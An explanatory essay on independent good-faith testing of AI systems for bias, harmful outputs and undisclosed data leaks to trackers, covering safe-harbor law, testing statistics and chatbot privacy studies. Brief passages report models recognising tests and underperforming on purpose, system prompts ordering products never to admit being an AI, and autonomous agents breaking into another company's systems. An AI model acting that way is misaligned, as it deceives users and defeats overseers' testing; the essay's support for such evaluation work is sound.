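# Good-faith research into bias and harmful outputs of AI systems: what independent testing can reveal

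## What good-faith research into AI outputs is, and what it checks

Good-faith research into AI outputs is testing by people outside the companies that build and sell AI systems, done to find harm and get it corrected. For example, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues found in *Tracking Conversations* (2026) that the chatbot services ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark were sending readable text from users' conversations to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records visits to a website. The services' privacy policies listed other recipients of data but not Clarity.

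In a letter of 15 April 2024, the US Department of Justice compared research into bias and other harmful AI outputs with computer security research. It said such testing can reveal sensitive data that a system collects or exposes without disclosure, and systems that are unsafe, inaccurate or ineffective for the uses their makers intend or advertise. The Department added that the research matters most where errors seriously harm individuals. It filed the letter in a copyright proceeding over an exemption for AI researchers. The Register of Copyrights recommended against the exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

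An output is anything an AI system produces, such as an answer, image, score, ranking, alert or match. A harmful output discriminates against, endangers, misleads or exposes someone, or helps someone else do so. Bias is narrower, a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or points of view, or in the errors it makes about them. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) recount that the US standards institute NIST regularly tested face-recognition products but did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades. So for years it missed that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

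A use is high-stakes when one wrong output can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, income or safety. Raji and colleagues list fields where outsiders have studied biased outcomes, including tenant screening, child welfare, criminal justice, hiring and immigration. In many of these, the person who suffers from an error is not the customer. For example, a company that makes policing software listens to police forces because they buy it, but the people officers stop based on its output have no contract with either.

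### The comparison with security research

Security researchers look for weaknesses in other people's software and report them so the owners can fix them before attackers exploit them. Some owners have responded with threats and lawsuits. In 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public, and use the findings primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer.

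*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) extends this definition to AI. Besides security flaws, the extended definition covers any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy would normally forbid users to draw out of the system. The conditions about purpose and harm are unchanged.

The widening matters because a break-in requires an intruder to do something the owner never authorised, whereas a harmful output can reach a customer who typed an ordinary question into a system running as designed. It is doubtful whether studying such outputs counts as security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Department's language "doesn't necessarily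 apply to all AI research". HackerOne (2026) has since drawn up a separate safe harbor for AI research. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that research meeting stated conditions will not lead to a lawsuit, a prosecution or the closure of an account.

Showing bias also takes more evidence than showing a security flaw. One successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, but one wrong answer about a woman is only weak evidence of bias against women, because a system that makes mistakes will make some about everybody. To show bias, the tester needs many outputs and something to compare them with.

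### Who controls the test

Developers test their own systems before release, and they know things outsiders can't find out unaided, such as where the training data came from. But they publish little detail about social harm. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored the detail each gave on bias, privacy and five other subjects, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to understand the test). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

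Part of that gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues gathered their material. They searched for outside papers that evaluated exactly these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so those papers were unlikely to score zero. They also scored how fully a test was described, not how good it was. They avoided the selection problem when they compared developers' reports with the same developers' earlier ones. That comparison shows that reporting on bias has declined, although unevenly. The quarterly average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and climbed back to 1.09 in the third. One employee of a developer told them that bias gets reasonable attention but, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay".

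A developer can also commission a test. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI vets and selects the members of its network of outside testers, commissions their work and decides whom to call on, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers may be excellent at the job, but they do not choose what to examine, and the developer may also decide what becomes public. Raji and colleagues cite the hiring-software company HireVue, which engaged the consultancy ORCAA to audit it, as a case of conflicted reporting in which the audited company stood between the auditor and the public.

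An independent tester is a person or body that neither built nor sells the system and whose conclusions the developer does not control. Asking who controls the conclusions is more useful than sorting audits into first-party, second-party and third-party, as auditors do. Under their convention, the human rights assessment that Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation to make of its entry into Myanmar counts as a third-party audit, but an academic or journalist who tests a product uninvited is not conducting an audit at all.

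*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which evaluators must be free to use their own judgement and to communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 international testing exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that contributing to a test is different from controlling it, but they do not conclude that Kenya could not have repeated the evaluation.

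Few testers of commercial AI would meet every condition of the stricter definition, because most reach the system through an account that the developer can close. The minimum definition is more practical for judging a single finding, but the stricter one helps explain why some findings are never made. A university group that relies on free credits from a developer can publish what it likes today and still hesitate over next year's project.

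Financial ties are the easiest of these to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose any they hold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds two practical reasons to use testers with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. Thousands of people are willing to test, far more than any company employs, and they come from places and professions that developers' staff do not.

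### What good faith requires

Unlike independence, which describes the tester's position, good faith describes the tester's conduct. It starts with the purpose of finding harm and having it corrected. Someone who discovers a real flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it is not acting in good faith.

The tester must also avoid causing the harm under study. To study where chatbots send personal information, Jazlan and colleagues invented a name and email address instead of using a real person's. They opened fresh accounts and sent one prompt to 13 services and two to the seven that offer a private mode. Under Anthropic's disclosure terms, as CyberScoop describes them, security researchers should likewise do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and should not copy out or delete data. A tester who comes across other people's records should therefore look at as few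 as possible and publish none.

Responsible reporting is the least settled part of good-faith research. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers disagreed about whether and when to warn a company, and whether to release the prompts that produced a bad result. Security practice only partly resolves this. Keeping a flaw secret until the owner has fixed it denies the method to attackers, but a hiring tool that marks down older applicants does harm without an attacker, and each month of silence means more rejected applicants. Bommasani and colleagues add that the same weakness often turns up in models from several developers, so a private warning to one of them leaves the others exposed.

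Two awkward cases show where the definition holds and where it bends.

A journalist opens accounts under invented names on a hiring website to see how its software ranks applicants, although the site's terms forbid it. Under Department of Justice policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not in itself enough for federal criminal charges. Reading other applicants' messages, knowing that her access did not extend to them, could still lead to charges. Breaking the terms does not by itself show bad faith. If it did, a company could rule out good-faith research into its product by adding a sentence to its terms. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. The journalist is acting in good faith if she sends no more applications than the comparison needs and makes sure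 that none of them takes an interview from a real candidate. She may still lose her accounts or face a civil suit, since the policy binds only federal prosecutors.

A competitor that publishes true flaws in a rival's product is a harder case. It meets the minimum definition of independence because it did not build the product and the rival does not control its conclusions. Reuel and colleagues in effect agree. Twenty of their sources came from developers that had tested rivals' models alongside their own, and the researchers counted the results on rivals as third-party. But a competitor gains from damaging its rival and can choose which true findings to publish.

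Commercial gain alone should not disqualify research from counting as good-faith. Security researchers collect bounties for the flaws they report, and academics build careers on theirs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, and finds political and ideological ones harder to identify and contain. A competitor can hardly recuse itself from its own study, but its work is still good-faith research if it discloses its interest, publishes its method so that others can repeat the test, runs the same test on its own product, and tells the rival about anything dangerous. Hiding the connection, or looking for flaws only to frighten customers, would make the work bad-faith. That should affect how the law and the company treat the tester, but any flaws found are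 still real, because the accuracy of a finding depends on the test.

A company is a poor judge of whether research into its own system was done in good faith. HackerOne advises that an organisation should not decide this alone, and that the two sides should look to common practice in the field if they cannot agree.

### Counting errors

Much of this research consists of counting how often a system is wrong, and about whom. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people for an illness that 1% of them have. That 1% is the base rate, meaning how common a condition or kind of conduct is among the people examined. The tool detects the illness in 80% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

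| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Three rates come out of the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it wrongly flags: 990 of 9,900, or 10%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct: 80 of 1,070, or about 7.5%.

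More than nine in ten of the people whom this tool flags are healthy, simply because the healthy outnumber the ill by 99 to 1. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

In a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, the same tool produces 1,600 correct flags and 800 false ones per 10,000 people, which raises its positive predictive value to about 67%. A seller who tested it there could truthfully advertise the 67% to a buyer who would get only 7.5% when using it on the general public. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because the tool is correct for 89.9% of the general public, while a tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99%.

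Which rate matters depends on what happens to a person who is flagged. A false alarm that leads to an arrest does far more harm than one that leads to a second blood test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, gives the example of a business that uses AI in hiring. The business may want high sensitivity so that it doesn't miss strong candidates, or high positive predictive value so that it screens out weak ones. A qualified applicant cares about the cases that the tool misses. A tool with 80% sensitivity passes over one qualified person in five. If it passes over one in ten qualified men and three in ten qualified women, it is biased regardless of its average.

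## What a test from outside can establish

Measuring a rate such as sensitivity takes much more evidence than showing that a system can go wrong. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot an ordinary question about a child's fever and it recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. If she has kept the record and can reproduce the advice, this one example proves that the chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose. To claim that it does so in 2% of fever questions, she needs a sample of questions that resembles what parents really ask, and a count of all the answers, including the harmless ones.

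*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that a public database lists more than 2,290 legal incidents involving material that AI tools invented, such as court cases that never happened. These incidents prove that the tools invent material, but they can't be used to calculate how often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers and litigants have filed. Few studies measure frequency, and Williams adds that they cover particular tools at single dates. They also don't grade how serious the errors are or measure how often a reader would catch them.

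### How much a clean result shows

A test that finds no failures does not rule out a fairly high failure rate. If a system fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who saw no failure in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

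The shortcut for this is the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples larger than 30 to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or complications. The rule also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the 300 trials concerned patients over 80 and none of those failed, a failure rate of up to about 6% is still plausible for that group.

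When a test finds failures, the tester reports a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through an example from Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, drew a response worse than a fixed refusal, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only the number of prompts that failed. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

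Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. Kaur calculated how often a test with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, would miss such failures altogether.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials show no failure | Trials needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

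A test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Comparing failure rates is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each. The same arithmetic applies to comparing a model's error rates about two groups of people.

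All these figures assume independent trials, and test prompts often aren't independent. If a tester writes 12 templates and makes 25 variants of each, she has 300 prompts, but the variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of just 0.1 within each template, the standard correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 300 prompts then carry roughly as much information as 88 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.4% instead of 1%. Similarly, if an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, they count together as one trial because they aren't independent.

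Researchers can also forecast rare failures from a smaller number of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities they observed grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast is useful only if the test queries resemble those the system receives in real use.

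### What each level of access adds

Most outside testers run black-box tests, in which they see only a system's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what further access would allow.

| What the tester can use | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Failures that a user could meet, error rates, gaps between groups |
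| Scores behind the outputs, such as the probability of each word | Signs of how close the system came to another answer, and a faster search for failures |
| Model internals, with the ability to retrain the model | Stronger attacks, hidden abilities, evidence about how the system reached an answer |
| Documents, training data, logs and staff | Causes of a failure, and what the developer knew and tried |

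Researchers call the middle levels of access "grey-box" and "white-box", but they disagree on what the terms mean. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean a partial view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the logs, instructions and connected databases of a deployed product, but not to the internals. A tester should therefore list exactly what she had access to.

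Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone can show that failures exist but not that they are absent. Their example is a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the model's internals, she could also check whether it represents users as conservative or liberal. Finding no such representation would be better evidence against flattery than any number of neutral replies, although her method might have been too weak to detect one.

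*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the particular system being examined. A developer's documents, by contrast, may describe a system that customers never use.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much different kinds of access improve an audit's accuracy. They built 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between their average predictions for two groups, then trained a second network to estimate each gap. Giving that network more queries usually cut its error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Giving it access to the classifiers' internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs and can be estimated from outputs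 alone. The tester still has to choose which gap matters, and that choice is central to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

The result was very different when Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the system's response to another input. With access only to outputs, the detector did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access to scores and internals raised its average to about 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a third experiment, detectors with full access to four language models scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. The classifiers in the first two experiments were far simpler than commercial products, so the exact numbers won't apply to those products. But the experiments support using black-box tests to measure bias, provided the outputs are genuine.

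Deeper access can also come with conditions that undo its value. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed beforehand, that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, and that the researchers could not query the main model involved, something any customer can do with a public chatbot.

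### Lower bounds and hard questions

Testers often call black-box findings a lower bound on a chatbot's failures, because they try only a few hundred of a practically endless number of possible inputs. Someone with more time would find more failures. So would someone with access to the model's internals, who could use automated attacks to produce strings of apparent gibberish that no human would think to type.

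That reasoning applies to what can go wrong. It doesn't apply to the percentage in the headline, which depends on how the tester chose the questions. Suppose a chatbot fails on 40% of a set of deliberately difficult questions, that such questions make up 1% of real use, and that it fails on 0.1% of everything else. The everyday rate is

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%.

The test result of 40% is 80 times too high as an estimate of the everyday failure rate, which is 0.5%, but it is the right figure for people who ask the difficult questions. If those people are having a medical emergency, the 40% matters more than the 0.5%. Part of the dispute over a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health-advice service, is about what scripted cases can show about real use.

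Test questions can differ from real ones in ways that are hard to see. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. They may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, since the real queries came from ordinary users and there is no large public collection of attackers' prompts. But a tester can't use even a perfect score to put a limit on the failure rate in ordinary use without showing how the two are related.

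A careful tester draws her questions from real use when she can. When she can't, she reports results separately for each type of question, so that anyone who knows how common each type is in real use can weight the results accordingly. If she knows nothing about how common the types are, she should claim only that the failures exist.

### Systems that change, vary or adapt

A company can change its product overnight without telling anyone and without changing the model. Most chatbot products use a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users don't see. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, examined the system prompts of 88 commercial products. Between 2024 and 2026, the average number of instructions that protect users more than doubled, but about 40% of the products had at least one that worked against users, such as an order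 never to admit to being an AI. A researcher who tests only the bare model, through a developer's programming interface, would miss the effects of these instructions.

The tester should use the product as customers do, record the date, settings and subscription, and save every output. She should also repeat some of the prompts at the end of the study. If the company later fails to reproduce a result, that may only mean the product has changed.

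A different result on a later test does not prove that the product has changed. If a system fails on 30 of 300 questions in March and on 18 of 300 new questions in June, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from slightly below zero to about 8 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference. Using the same questions both times gives a more precise comparison.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A prompt that fails one time in ten will look safe in 90% of single runs, and a tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put about 90 safety prompts to several models, first three times each and then many more times at different levels of randomness.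 Models that looked alike in the short test could have substantially different failure rates in the long one. Broadwater's failure counts include gibberish as well as dangerous answers.

Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the system responds to it, but testers need new prompts to learn how far the result extends. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. A tester should publish the number of prompts and the number of runs of each. When claiming that a failure can occur, she should also say how often it recurred, for instance in 3 of 20 attempts.

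Personalization is harder to test because a system that remembers its users may answer a new account quite differently from one with a year of conversations behind it. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that tests with simulated users and no memory miss harms that develop over long use, and that people in the same demographic group can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Cha does not measure how much such tests miss. A tester can start with fresh accounts, then build up different histories in otherwise identical ones and ask the same questions again. To learn what happens to real users, she has to recruit some and follow them over time, which requires effort from them and reduces their privacy. Results from fresh accounts are still valid for new users, and she should describe them that way.

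A system may behave differently because someone is testing it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the precedent of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. An AI developer who knows the test questions can likewise correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Some models can also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, with no instruction from the developer.

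Testers can make a test harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts, wording prompts as real users would, and keeping some questions unpublished. They can also compare the results with records of actual use. Kaur also recommends a positive control, running the same test on a model known to have the flaw. If the test finds the flaw there only half the time, one clean result on another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it. Even a good control can mislead if only the second model recognises the test.

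## Finding undisclosed collection and exposure of personal data

Researchers record what a user's browser sends during a chatbot conversation to find out where the user's questions go, since the chatbot's answers don't reveal this. They look mainly for third-party trackers, which are code from another company that records what users do on a website or app and sends the data to that company. Website owners install trackers to count visitors, find faults and learn which advertisements bring in customers.

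Exposure is a separate problem, in which strangers can reach personal data in places such as a public training set, a model's answers or an unprotected database. Researchers find this data by searching those places directly.

### Recording what a service sends

Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 popular chatbots in April 2026. They followed the same steps for each one:

1. They opened a new account in a fresh browser.
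2. They sent one fixed prompt, "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health question with a hint about location.
3. They recorded everything the browser sent until the answer was complete, including web addresses, cookies and the contents of each message.
4. They unpacked the recorded data, because trackers often compress or encode it.
5. They searched it for the prompt, the answer, the chat's title and web address, and the account holder's name and email address.
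6. They identified the owner of every domain that had received a match.

Encryption doesn't prevent any of this, because the researchers control the browser that does the encrypting.

Some of the data is harder to recognise because trackers often receive an email address as a hash, a string of characters that a formula computes from the address. The hash doesn't show the address, but the same address always gives the same hash, so a company that receives it from two websites can tell that one person uses both. Jazlan and colleagues used an email address they had made up, so they could compute its hash under each common formula and search for those hashes. They found hashed addresses going from the chatbot service SeaArt to TikTok and from Perplexity to Singular, an advertising company.

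Identifying who receives the data takes some judgement. ChatGPT's website exchanges data with openai.com, a separate domain owned by the same company, so Jazlan and colleagues did not count it as a third party.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) extended the method in *Penny for Your Prompts*. In May 2026 they tested 42 services, of which 25 were general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They released the results that October, ahead of formal publication. On the general-purpose services they asked about the weather, opened a second chat to ask for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and then switched between the two chats. On the health services they described symptoms of anxiety and asked about medication, and on the legal services they asked about immigration status.

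Recorded traffic shows that data left the browser, but not what triggered the transfer. To find the cause, Bekos and colleagues repeated part of the study in VisibleV8, a modified browser that logs every item a page's code reads. They ran separate sessions in which they submitted a prompt, opened an old chat, deleted one, scrolled, or clicked an unrelated button. Comparing the sessions let them match each leak to an action and see which part of the page the tracker had read.

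### From sign-up to a named conversation

Suppose a woman opens an account with a chatbot whose web pages contain a tracker. The tracker's code loads with the page and stores a cookie, a small file containing an identification number, in her browser. When she submits the sign-up form, the code sends her email address and that number to the tracker's owner.

She then asks about medication for anxiety. The chatbot answers and gives the chat a title, such as "Anxiety medication options", which the website also uses as the title of the page. When she opens another chat and comes back, the tracker treats her return as a visit to a new page and sends the page's title with the same identification number. The tracker's owner can now use that number to connect her email address to the subject of her question.

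Trackers also collect page titles on ordinary websites, where a title such as "Men's Running Shoes" reveals little. Bekos and colleagues think that chatbot companies installed standard trackers without allowing for how much more a chat title reveals. A lawsuit against Perplexity alleged that the company deliberately traded users' conversations for advertising benefits. Researchers can't tell from recorded traffic which explanation is right, because the traffic would look the same in both cases.

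Bekos and colleagues examined when nine services leaked chat data. Six leaked the chat's title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted a question, and all nine leaked the title when the user opened an earlier chat. A test that stopped after one prompt would have missed the leaks on three services. Only Writesonic leaked data when the user deleted a chat, sending the chat's title to Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring website use.

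Trackers also received exact prompts in other ways. You.com put the user's prompt in the page's web address, so every tracker that recorded the address received the prompt. On average, each prompt on You.com led to 92 messages to Google that contained the prompt. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Microsoft Clarity copied the user's question from the text box before the chat had a title.

Thirteen of the general-purpose services leaked conversation titles, and some also leaked prompts. Bekos and colleagues then checked whether the companies that received this data could also have learned who the user was.

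| What the trackers received | Number of services |
|---|---|
| One company received the email address and conversation in the same message | 2 |
| One company received both, in separate messages with a shared identifier | 4 |
| One company received both, with no shared identifier | 2 |
| Different companies received the email address and the conversation | 3 |
| Trackers received the conversation but not the email address | 2 |

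On six services, the researchers saw information that would let a company link a name to a conversation. On two others, Kimi and PolyBuzz, the company would have had to link them another way, such as by noticing that both messages came from the same internet address.

The specialised services did no better, although people tell them more sensitive things. Eight of the 17 services leaked titles and also sent the user's email address to a tracker. For seven of them, the same company received both. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and email address in the same message to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

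### How common the leaks are

Jazlan and colleagues found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party, 15 shared chat addresses or identifiers, and three sent readable conversation text. These findings vary in seriousness, because the 17 include any chatbot that contacted an outside company, even a company that only monitors errors, whereas the three sent the user's question and parts of the chatbot's answers. That is enough to reconstruct what the person asked and what advice they got.

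The seriousness of a leaked chat address depends on who can open it. *LeakyLM*, a 2026 report by researchers at the Madrid institute IMDEA Networks, found that Grok's chats were open by default to anyone with the address, so a tracker that received the address could have read the conversation. ChatGPT and Claude opened a chat only for its owner unless the owner had shared it. In a reply with the same main title, the blogger ndurner objected that the report was more dramatic than its evidence justified, since only Grok and some versions of Perplexity could have given trackers access to conversations through an address. That criticism is fair as it applies to access through addresses, but ChatGPT was also sending Google Analytics the titles of free users' chats, and a title alone can reveal a diagnosis.

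In the larger study, Bekos and colleagues found that 21 of 42 services leaked chat titles to trackers and nine leaked exact prompts. More than 70% of the tracker traffic from the general-purpose services went to Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta. Because these companies have trackers on so many services, someone who switches chatbots may still be sending data to the same companies.

The two studies disagree about some services. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark and ChatOn sent Clarity the full prompt and the user's email address. Testing a few weeks later, Bekos and colleagues found that both services leaked titles but not prompts, and that Genspark sent no email address to any tracker. The services may have changed their settings in between, or the teams may have decoded Clarity's data differently. Either way, a leak that one team documented is stronger evidence than the other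 team's failure to find one.

Both studies concentrated on popular services with websites and left out mobile apps, so their results can't establish what share of all chatbots leak. Bekos and colleagues also tested only free accounts, from one location in the United States, and accepted every request to allow tracking. According to LeakyLM, refusing optional cookies stopped several trackers on Claude and Grok, but Grok still sent chat titles to Google Analytics.

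Tracking may also differ between users of the same service. Accounts with a Gmail address sent 24% of their traffic to trackers, compared with 19% for accounts with another address. Bekos and colleagues ran only one session per service with each kind of account, so they treat this difference as something to investigate rather than as established.

Private modes probably reduce the problem. In private chats, Jazlan and colleagues saw no conversation text, titles, names or email addresses reach a third party. The number of pairs of chatbot and third-party domain fell from 178 to 13, but this exaggerates the improvement because the 178 pairs came from all 20 chatbots and the 13 only from those with a private mode. The paper lists seven chatbots with a private mode, while their project page lists ten.

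LeakyLM, by contrast, reports that chat addresses and identifying data went to outside companies whether or not people used private or incognito mode. The results may differ partly because of when each team started recording. Jazlan and colleagues began only once the private chat was open, so they would have missed anything the website sent while the user was logging in. Private mode is worth using for sensitive questions, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it completely.

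### Comparing the traffic with what users were told

To establish that a data transfer was undisclosed, researchers also have to check what the company told its users in its privacy policy. All 20 policies that Jazlan and colleagues examined described uses such as analytics, advertising or support. Eight named none of the third parties that the researchers saw receiving data. The policies for Claude and OpenRouter listed many of the recipients and the kinds of data shared.

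A transfer of personal data can be unreasonable even when it is disclosed. Claude's website sent each logged-in user's name and email address to Intercom, which supplies its customer-support window, even if the user never opened the window. LeakyLM argues that this may break the European rule against processing more personal data than a purpose requires.

Bekos and colleagues found that advertising trackers were collecting chat titles on the pages of several services that stated they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising. The services' policies mentioned trackers that count page views and clicks, but not that a page view on a chatbot can include the subject of the conversation.

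OpenAI lets outside developers build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and connect them to other services through plug-ins called Actions. Jazlan and colleagues cite two audits that compared plug-ins with their privacy policies. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the specifications of Actions, which list the data each one requests, and found that only 5.8% clearly disclosed their data collection. Some requested data that OpenAI prohibits them from collecting. Carrillo and colleagues (2026) could not match the data transmitted by more than 37% of GPTs to a disclosure. Auditing specifications can cover many plug-ins quickly, but it can't confirm what data users actually sent.

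Browser assistants are extensions that can read the pages a person visits, including pages behind a login, so they have access to much more than a chatbot's own website does. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 20 websites, half public and half private. They routed a laptop's traffic through a program that decrypted and saved it. On private sites they logged in to their own accounts, so the medical and student records at risk were theirs. They asked each assistant to summarise the page and then to answer a question about it.

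One assistant, Merlin, collected what the researchers typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax agency's refund page. It also sent users' questions to Google Analytics. None of the ten assistants tracked ordinary activity such as scrolling and clicking unless the user was using them.

Another assistant, Harpa, collected full page contents on all 20 sites, although the company said on its Chrome store page that it did not collect user data. Vekaria and colleagues call this a clear violation of its own privacy practices. However, their table of the assistants' disclosures shows that Harpa declared collecting website content and browsing history. So the company disclosed the collection in one statement and denied it in another.

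An assistant has to read a user's medical record to summarise it, so sending the page to the company's server is not alarming in itself. Sending her question on to an advertising company is different, because she gets nothing from it. Perplexity's assistant sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server then fetched the page. The server couldn't log in as the user, so it never saw her private pages, but the assistant couldn't summarise them either. Wiseone instead asked for the user's consent on each new website.

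Vekaria and colleagues also say that collecting health records without proper consent clearly violates HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This is doubtful because HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and companies working for them, and usually doesn't cover a browser extension that a patient installs for herself.

### Companies' responses and the lawsuits

ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that were collecting conversation data during Bekos and colleagues' study, and the researchers confirmed the removal before submitting their paper. They notified the other services, and TheLawGPT fixed its tracker's settings. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the findings to the responsible teams, while Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged the message. The IMDEA researchers sent their findings on Grok to its maker, xAI, and had received no response when they published.

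Perplexity removed Meta's tracker on 3 April 2026, three days after a user named David Noel sued Perplexity, Meta and Google. LeakyLM credits the lawsuit, not its own research, for the change. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) reports that Noel accused Perplexity of forwarding full and partial transcripts, even in incognito mode. He withdrew the case on 1 May, before any of the companies answered the complaint. He can file it again, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

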